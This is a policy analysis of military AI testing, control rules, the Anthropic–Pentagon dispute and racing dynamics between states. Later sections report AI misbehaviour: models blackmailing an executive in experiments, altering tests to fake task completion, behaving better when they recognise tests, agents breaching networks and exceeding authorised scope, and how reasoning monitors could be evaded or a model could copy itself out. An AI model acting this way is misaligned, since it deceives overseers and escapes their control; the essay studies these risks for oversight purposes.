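The Pentagon promised in 2020 to test its AI for as long as it stayed in use. NATO made nearly the same promise in 2021, and China urged other governments that year to make military AI reliable and controllable. Publishing such statements takes little effort. They are better evidence that a government values safety if it also writes binding rules, pays people to check that officials follow them, and sometimes refuses to field a weapon that has failed testing.

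### What the promises cover

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 has six principles, which are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO took most of its wording on reliability and governability from the American text. A revised strategy in July 2024 kept the six principles and called for a testing network across the alliance, though the public summary doesn't include a budget for it.

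In 2021, a committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI in general, mainly for civilian developers, suppliers and users. That December, the government submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. The paper is partly diplomacy, since in it the government urges major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and it does not commit China's own forces to any particular test.

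In June 2026 President Trump added definitions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

| Text | Reliability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | Testing of safety, security and effectiveness within defined uses | People can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |
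| NATO principles, 2021 | Much the same, with robustness in place of effectiveness, and certification | Much the same, plus appropriate interaction between people and machines |
| Chinese ethical norms, 2021 | AI should be trustworthy | People can decline an AI service, leave it or suspend it at any time |
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | States should make military AI more reliable | Weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time |
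| US memorandum, 2026 | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | People can monitor a system and its results, and correct it as needed |

An off switch protects troops from a system that attacks its own side, but it protects civilians only if the person controlling it notices the danger to them and wants to spare them. When commanders plan a strike knowing that it will kill bystanders, a system that carries it out is working as intended, so the American and NATO promises about unintended behaviour don't apply. NATO's lawfulness principle does apply, because it requires compliance with humanitarian law, which American forces must obey whether or not an AI principle mentions it.

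Control over military AI can also protect political leaders. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, answers to the Communist Party, so if operators lost control of a weapon, the Party would lose control of it too. The June 2026 memorandum likewise stresses the constitutional chain of command.

The memorandum also addresses the risk posed by suppliers, which the 2020 principles did not mention. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see this rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A company might consider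 a remote shut-off a safety feature in case its model misbehaves, but a general might fear losing a battle because of it.

China's promise of human control is also narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, operate without any human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own to do more than their makers expected. Few military commanders would want a weapon with all five features, and on a plain reading the ban would not cover a lethal drone that can be switched off.

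### Chinese doubts about Chinese systems

Chinese military writers discuss reliability more frankly when they write for one another. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles from 2017 to 2022. The defence experts who wrote them worried about poor data, inadequate testing and vulnerable networks. Several doubted that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they did not understand, and many thought China was behind the United States.

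These articles are better evidence of military demand than the position paper, because their authors were discussing how to win wars and had little to gain from impressing foreign diplomats. But they may have exaggerated the shortcomings to attract funding, and they do not speak for the leadership. Most wrote before large language models became widely available.

Such doubts do not seem to have stopped adoption. In *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 report on generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, the security company Recorded Future found that PLA writers recognised the technology's risks. It judged that the PLA had nonetheless quickly adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and was probably using them for intelligence work.

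### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added the ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits.

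An autonomous weapon needs two senior approvals. The first comes from the department's head of policy, its head of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second is required before fielding, and the head of acquisition replaces the head of research for that review. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that its operators can understand its displays and know how to switch it on and off. Lawyers must also review the weapon, and the deputy secretary can't waive that requirement even in an emergency.

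The exemptions from this senior review cover a supervised gun or missile battery that defends a base or ship against sudden or massed attack, as long as it doesn't select people as targets. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests. The exemption allows for how little time defenders have, but it removes a check from the kind of weapon that has most often fired on friendly forces.

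The department has not published a list of the weapons that have passed or failed the review. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", lacks a clear definition. One officer could apply it to each shot and another to the decision whether to send a drone into an area.

### The missing revision

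Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, until 3 September 2026, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July Tan still described the update as pending. No new version appears to have become public by early December, and Vincent doesn't list one among Project Agincourt's near-term milestones.

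Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished a text without releasing it. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, so the defence committees could know more than the public. Until officials publish a new text, the public cannot tell whether the approvals, the exemptions or the definition of an autonomous weapon have changed.

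The memorandum gives conflicting hints about what a revision would contain. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability here means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues its given objectives. The memorandum calls for standard test methods within 120 days and for a national security test range, although the range depends on funding from Congress.

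It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with the guidance issued under it. That guidance banned certain uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy and a classified annex, so some of the new limits may be secret.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees the armed services' tests of major weapons and reports its findings to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. About 20 of the 126 positions were already vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,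 watchdog warns* (2026).

The office had recovered to 45 positions by that September. But the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026). That works out at about 48 civilian positions for every 100 programmes before the cut and 26 afterwards, excluding military staff and contractors. Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

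The office lost expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that drove Excalibur shells and Skydio drones off course in Ukraine. It also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew. Its oversight is thinnest on fast-track projects. In February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track buying route, the middle tier of acquisition, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of these projects.

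The findings come from GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The auditors identified a higher risk of hidden faults, but they did not identify a case in which a weapon had reached troops with such a fault because of the cuts. It is early to expect one, since a weapon may take years to go from testing to combat. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of the fast-track projects.

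Hegseth's decision is easier to defend than it sounds if only repair costs count. The Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis since the Gettysburg shot down one of its own jets. Testers would have to prevent five or six such repair bills every year to be worth $300 million. But this comparison leaves out lost jets, any deaths, and the possibility of a fault like the Mark 14 torpedo's, which disabled a whole class of weapon during a war.

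A second GAO report, from October 2026, examined whether AI projects follow the department's own principles. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of its more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps toward following the principles. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The survey shows that some projects depart from the tenets, but it is too small to establish how many. Even if the ten were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

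The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that it is "not a department instruction". Project officials therefore risk less by ignoring it than they would by ignoring a binding rule. The auditors also asked the Pentagon to address the staff shortage in its responsible AI office. The Pentagon agreed, but had not done so by 22 October.

### New rules from Congress

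Congress has moved in the opposite direction. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains several provisions on testing and control.

- Section 1533 creates a team to write a common framework for assessing AI, with performance standards, testing procedures and a check against the ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, as ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) summarises the law.
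- Section 1535 sets up a committee on the future of advanced AI. Its work includes assessing whether people can override AI through technical, policy or other controls, DefenseScoop reported, and it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.
- Section 6603 tells the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI according to their risk. Lawfare, a website on national security law, adds that another provision, section 1061, gives Congress more insight into the Pentagon's legal reasoning on autonomous weapons.

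These are binding duties, but they mostly require officials to write standards and reports. The Pentagon could meet every deadline in section 1533 and still field a system that scored badly, unless the framework specifies what happens after a poor score. By 2028 the Pentagon will have replaced many of the commercial models it uses today. Congress has also had trouble getting answers before. It told the operational test office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, and the office had not reported by May.

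The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act would go further. Liang reports that it would turn the directive's review into law and require a way for operators to intervene, a manual fallback and records of how a weapon chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which would help with faults that are hard to see or trace, such as a wrong entry in a target list. The draft would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it would make the operational test office responsible for checking autonomous weapons in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

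### Code that nobody has checked

The Pentagon has also made a binding rule, on its own initiative, for code written by AI. The instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, treats such code as "unverified input", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used.

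The last requirement resembles the signed records in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, because an engineer who finds a fault in code written by one model can look for other software that the same model wrote. The instruction also encourages using AI to deliver software faster, so the department evidently believes it can speed up delivery and still check the software.

Reviewers may become the bottleneck. If AI triples the amount of safety-critical code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has a third as much time per change. Managers will then have to hire more reviewers, slow the work down or accept quicker checks. Neither Harper's account nor MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* mentions extra money for reviewers.

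### Allies and China

Britain has a comparable rule in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which makes named senior officers responsible for the risks of AI and requires evidence of safety throughout a system's life. France set up an agency for defence AI in 2024 with a planned budget of about €300 million a year, but most of its work is development, and the share spent on independent testing isn't public. NATO buys few weapons, so it depends on member states to apply its principles. There appears to be no public count of testers or of rejected AI systems across the alliance.

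New Chinese regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. They apply to equipment in general and cover performance tests, operational tests and checks on equipment already in service, much like the stages in Western armies. Outsiders don't know what the PLA spends on testing AI, how independent its testers are or how often they reject a system. This makes it hard to judge the claim in Trump's memorandum that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. China's public principles are compatible with both carelessness and care exercised in secret.

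### Who signed the international texts

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, but countries that endorse it agree to review AI weapons for legality, test them within their defined uses throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch them off. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

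A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where both the United States and China backed a general call to action. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a list of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35, but the United States and China were not.

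The principles at A Coruña covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and robust testing. The United States and China both claim to want these things for their own forces, so their decision not to sign doesn't show that they prefer unreliable weapons. They may have objected to giving other countries a say in how they use their weapons. A state can gain from a reliable missile whether or not it signs anything, but some of the benefit of sharing information about oversight goes to its rivals.

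### When governments hold a system back

A government gives up more by refusing to field a capable weapon than by publishing a principle, so such a refusal would be the strongest evidence that it values safety. Public examples are few and small, such as the Pentagon's caution with Replicator's drone boats. France has said it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it had no such weapon to give up.

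In the best-known refusal of 2026, Anthropic, a supplier, turned down contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It could reasonably argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon. But defending its right to decide did not show that the models were reliable enough.

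Armies may also refuse systems without telling anyone. If a weapon failed its review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon would probably drop it without saying so, because announcing the failure would embarrass the weapon's maker and inform the enemy. The lack of public refusals is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

The wording of the American principles has changed little since 2020, and the 2026 memorandum adds robustness and steerability. The rules have become more detailed, apart from the cancelled guidance and the unpublished revision. But spending on independent testing has fallen sharply. The Pentagon has cut testers while buying more AI, which suggests that it values assurance less than its principles imply.

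## Whether military demand reduces the risk of losing control of AI

An army could insist on controllable weapons and still buy AI that its operators can't reliably stop. Armies have long experience with keeping a drone's off switch working despite jamming, dust and tired operators, but almost none with AI agents that can write code and use a network, and that may interfere with their own off switches.

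### How misalignment differs from unreliability

Unlike an unreliable system, which pursues the right objective badly, a misaligned system pursues a different objective and may do so well. CNAS explains why the usual remedies for unreliability can fail when a system is misaligned.

Extra capability normally helps, but it can make a misaligned system more harmful. Suppose targeting software has learned to treat every convoy of parked lorries as military, including aid convoys. An upgrade that raises its hit rate from 60 to 90 per cent also makes it hit 50 per cent more aid convoys.

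Tests may not reveal the fault. CNAS describes an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent learned to go right. Every training run looked like a success, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. A planning system trained only on tactical victories might look equally good until a victory threatened to widen the war.

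Errors caused by misalignment also tend to add up rather than cancel out. If a logistics program misjudges each of 100 deliveries by a tonne, sometimes too much and sometimes too little, the total will typically be off by about 10 tonnes. If it always errs in the same direction, the total will be off by 100 tonnes. A misaligned system is also more likely than a faulty torpedo to counteract attempts to correct it.

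The worst misbehaviour so far has occurred in artificial experiments. In 2025 Anthropic gave leading models access to a fictional company's email, from which they could learn that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. The models regularly blackmailed him. Critics reasonably called the set-up unrealistic. But milder problems have appeared in ordinary work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests of its own code so that it seemed to have completed a task.

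### Models that recognise a test

Acceptance testing relies on a system behaving in service as it did in the test. According to CNAS, in some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more, so the awareness had probably improved its test results. Both models date from 2025, and the figures for current models may differ.

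Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5 per cent of tasks when it sees no sign of a test, and in 0.1 per cent when it recognises one. If it recognises a tenth of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 4.5 per cent, close to the true 5 per cent. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, they will measure about 1.1 per cent, and a buyer who allows 2 per cent will accept the model. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

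Buyers can make deception harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes spot a plan to deceive in it. If a buyer rejects every model whose reasoning contains such a plan, a developer could pass by training the model to leave the plan out of its reasoning, even if the model still carried out the plan. CNAS recommends test environments that closely imitate real military networks, which would at least make tests harder for models to recognise.

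### Precautions that serve both purposes

Some precautions work regardless of why an AI agent fails. An agent with access to only a few files can't leak the others, whether it is badly programmed, misaligned or following instructions planted by an enemy.

An alleged breach in 2026 shows the overlap. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), WIRED reported that a contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access, and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If WIRED is right, ordinary access limits and monitoring should have stopped the agent, whether or not anyone knew why it sent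 the data.

Army Cyber Command starts its AI agents on basic tasks in a sealed test environment, and people check their work and retrain them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that none of the agents "have strayed to this point".

Monitoring is much more effective when operators shut an agent down after catching it in a harmful action. Suppose monitors catch 95 per cent of an agent's harmful actions, and the agent attempts 20. If operators block each one they catch but let the agent continue, about one will succeed. If they shut the agent down at the first one they catch, the chance that any succeeds is only 5 per cent. An army may be reluctant to shut down an agent in the middle of an operation.

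Independent evaluation can also serve both purposes. CNAS proposes exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model. The team gets the same access to email or code that the model has and tries to do harm without being caught. Because the exercise tests the safeguards and not the model, a model that recognises tests can't distort the results. An army worried about spies would have good reason to run the same exercise. CNAS also suggests buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's.

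### Skills that make an agent harder to control

An army needs a model that keeps secrets from people without clearance and may have to deceive an enemy, while a company can train a model to be honest with everyone. The army's model has to learn whom it may deceive and when, which is harder to teach and to check than general honesty.

A model that attacks enemy networks must steal passwords, hide its activity and keep its access after defenders notice it. It would need much the same skills to copy itself out of its own side's computers. If it did, its operators would lose most of their power to change it or shut it down. CNAS expects national security agencies to face this problem early because they are the most likely to use models with the best offensive cyber skills.

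A model with these skills won't necessarily use them against its operators. CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely. The Army's planned use of deception is also fairly harmless, since it wants decoys that lure attackers' agents into wasting their computing budget.

The pressure to loosen controls is clearer. The Army wants agents that can respond to thousands of automated attacks without waiting for a person. It has not settled which actions they may take, but Eubank is already asking, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Loosening the guardrails in stages is sensible if each stage produces good evidence, but much less sensible if the only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

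### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An army that wants full control of its software may object to limits its supplier has built in. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under rules written for government customers. That September it asked to be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic maintains that it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

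Talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had usually reserved that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon holds that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose and that private vendors should not dictate operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he accepts the military's right to make operational decisions. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he describes the two exceptions as limits on "high-level usage areas".

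Courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one Defense Department designation of Anthropic as a supply risk, ruling that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems and that its technology was "no riskier" than other AI whose workings are opaque, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

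On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

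By that reasoning, a safeguard can count as a supply risk just as sabotage can. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, so other suppliers have an incentive to build in fewer limits. Still, the Pentagon's concern is real, because a model that refuses a lawful order in the middle of a battle is unreliable from its commander's point of view, however good its reason.

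The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

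Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic says it kept. Michael may have meant the company's ordinary commercial terms. If not, the two sides disagree about what their dispute was over.

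### Who decides, and whether the models work

The dispute is about both authority and engineering. Better test results would not resolve Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, because a perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance easier. Its objection to autonomous weapons is at least partly about reliability, which testers could investigate by measuring how often a model picks the wrong target in realistic conditions.

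Neither court did anything of the kind. The judges decided whether officials had obeyed procurement law and the Constitution.

On its own, neither of Anthropic's two limits would do much to prevent loss of control. A ban on autonomous weapons rules out one dangerous use, but a model could also escape its operators' control while writing code or managing a network.

### The incidents of 2026

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

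Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee in September that AI agents often do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI to monitor AI. An army might keep tighter control by running agents on isolated networks, but it would usually know less about a model than the company that trained it.

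That same month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Delaying a product because of a control problem is costly, and armies have seldom done so in public. It is unclear whether military customers influenced OpenAI's decision.

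### What military buyers changed afterwards

The Pentagon kept buying AI after the incidents. On 31 August it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). People had long expected this, and a chatbot for office staff is less dangerous than an agent with hacking tools, so the decision is only weak evidence that the Pentagon was indifferent to the incidents.

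The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code took effect eight days later. MeriTalk reports that it requires approved AI services to let officials audit and monitor their use. This would help against a misaligned model, but there is no public sign that the incidents prompted the rule.

Officials can write requirements for a model's behaviour into contracts. In October they issued standard terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, to carry out an earlier order from Trump against "woke AI". A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Buyers may also ask about safeguards and evaluations. A clause on agents that exceed their authority could use the same notice process, but give suppliers much less time to respond.

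Congress has responded more directly. Within two weeks of the Hugging Face attack, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate bill introduced on 29 September would require large Pentagon suppliers to report evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions. Suppliers would have seven days to report worrying behaviour once they judged it material (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

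This proposal is the closest thing yet to a military requirement about loss of control, but it is not law. It deals mostly with theft, sabotage and disloyal staff, and its notification system grew out of a bill from June, before the attack (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). Such proposals often become law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, but the 2027 act may be delayed until early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

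Buyers may have asked for more in private. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that the companies were offering ideas in order to keep their federal contracts. If those ideas became working safeguards, government demand did some good, though outsiders can't yet measure it.

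### Why a racing state endangers itself

An army may underspend on dangers that fall mainly on other people. Superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would also endanger its builder. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, which are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

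A rival government would then have reason to attack the project or steal its results. If the project succeeded anyway, a system able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's army. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and such rapid improvement would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of controlling it. A race would also draw money and researchers away from work on control. Even if engineers kept the system under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country.

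Katzke and Futerman show why a government might accept the risk of losing control of AI, though they don't estimate that risk. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own project, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. Better engineering could even encourage racing, since a government that cut the risk of losing control to 2 per cent would race if it saw only a 3 per cent chance of China building superintelligence.

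Their remedy is an agreement that each side can verify. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two figures, but their explanation requires this order.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, the expected value of holding back is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one ninth. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above one half.

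The argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep pace and no one gains a decisive advantage. But if the jump did come, learning from accidents, as militaries usually do, would be of little use. After losing the submarine Thresher, the US Navy tightened its rules for the submarines it still had, but a state that lost control of a superintelligence might have no chance to apply the lesson.

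### Evidence that would show more

Armies already have good reasons to pay for shutdown mechanisms, access limits and monitoring, which also give some protection against a misaligned model. They have less reason to pay for checking whether a model behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises one will pass their current tests.

The Pentagon would provide strong evidence of wider demand if it required suppliers to pass red-team exercises like those CNAS proposes, and then rejected a more capable model that failed in favour of a weaker one that its monitors could contain. Withdrawing an agent's access after an incident, despite some disruption to operations, would also be evidence of wider demand.

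Researchers could test whether military demand changes the models themselves by giving military and civilian versions of the same model tasks that neither could easily recognise as tests. If the civilian version exceeded its authority in 1 per cent of tasks and the military version in 0.4 per cent, 1,000 tasks per version would be too few to distinguish the two rates with confidence, but 5,000 would be enough. A lower rate in the military version would suggest that military customers had obtained better control than the civilian market provides.

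## What happens when rival states make the same choice

Most of the calculations so far are for one army, with its rival's choices held fixed. But rivals face the same decision at about the same time, and each cares mainly about how its weapons compare with the other's. If both make their systems equally reliable, neither gains an advantage, though accidents may become less likely.

### A game with two states

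In a model with two states, each chooses between a fast system worth 40 and an assured one worth 85, the values used in the sums on early fielding. A state that chooses the fast system while its rival chooses the assured one gets a bonus, b, for fielding first. Each state that chooses the fast system also causes harm, K, to both states, such as a greater risk of an accidental clash or of the escaped pathogens and computer viruses that worry Danzig. A state's payoff is its own value minus its rival's, minus K for each state that chose the fast system.

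If both choose assurance, each gets 85 − 85 = 0. If both go fast, each gets −2K. If only one goes fast, it gets

(40 + b) − 85 − K = b − 45 − K

and its slower rival gets 45 − b − K.

Against a rival that chooses assurance, going fast pays only if b − 45 is more than K. Against a rival that goes fast, a state has to compare 45 − b − K with −2K, and the condition turns out to be the same. So the best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does. With b = 60 and K = 10, the payoffs are:

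| Own choice | Rival chooses assurance | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 0 | −25 |
| Fast | 5 | −20 |

Going fast leaves a state better off by 5 in both columns, so both states do it and end at −20, when they could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A state that goes fast does 2K of harm to the pair but counts only the K that falls on itself. Trust would help in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma but not here, because a state that was sure its rival would hold back would still go fast to gain the 5.

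Reliability and capability are complements in this game, since the 40 and the 85 come from the formula for military value. This makes an assured system worth 45 more than a fast one, but the race continues if the bonus for being first is large enough to outweigh that gap. Better technology may not end the race. If capability doubles, the gap grows from 45 to 90, but the bonus may also double, to 120. The shared cost would then have to exceed 30 to stop the race, up from 15. If the bonus stays at 60, the assured system is clearly the better choice. The result depends on whether arriving first becomes more valuable as weapons improve, which probably varies with the weapon. A month's lead might decide a campaign if it is in cyberattack tools, but not if it is in truck-repair software.

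Competition can have the opposite effect when buyers suffer from unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI system to other firms, which bear losses when the system misbehaves. Competition among those firms generally raises investment in safety, because they will pay more for a safer system. An army that loses soldiers to faulty software resembles these firms. But the firms in the paper do not gain by being first to use a worse system, and they do not share a K with their competitors.

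### Other models of racing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are mainly concerned with an economy in which AI agents do more work than people have time to check. In a short passage on geopolitics, they give each state the payoff

U = m − ψm′

where m is its own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ is the strength of the rivalry. If aligning AI with human intentions slows the growth of capability, each state cuts alignment to the "minimum viable floor", below the level that would be best for everyone.

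The result depends heavily on that condition. Where alignment makes a system more useful to its owner, the same formula leads the state to increase alignment. Rivalry also affects the result less than it seems to. A state can't change its rival's capability by cutting its own alignment, so it would cut alignment to the minimum even if ψ were zero. It does so because U contains no cost for misalignment, as if K were zero. Catalini and his co-authors justify this on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one, which is how a frightened government might think.

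*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include the danger. In its model, firms divide resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as both states above end at −20. Mergers can help in some cases, but the United States and China don't have that option.

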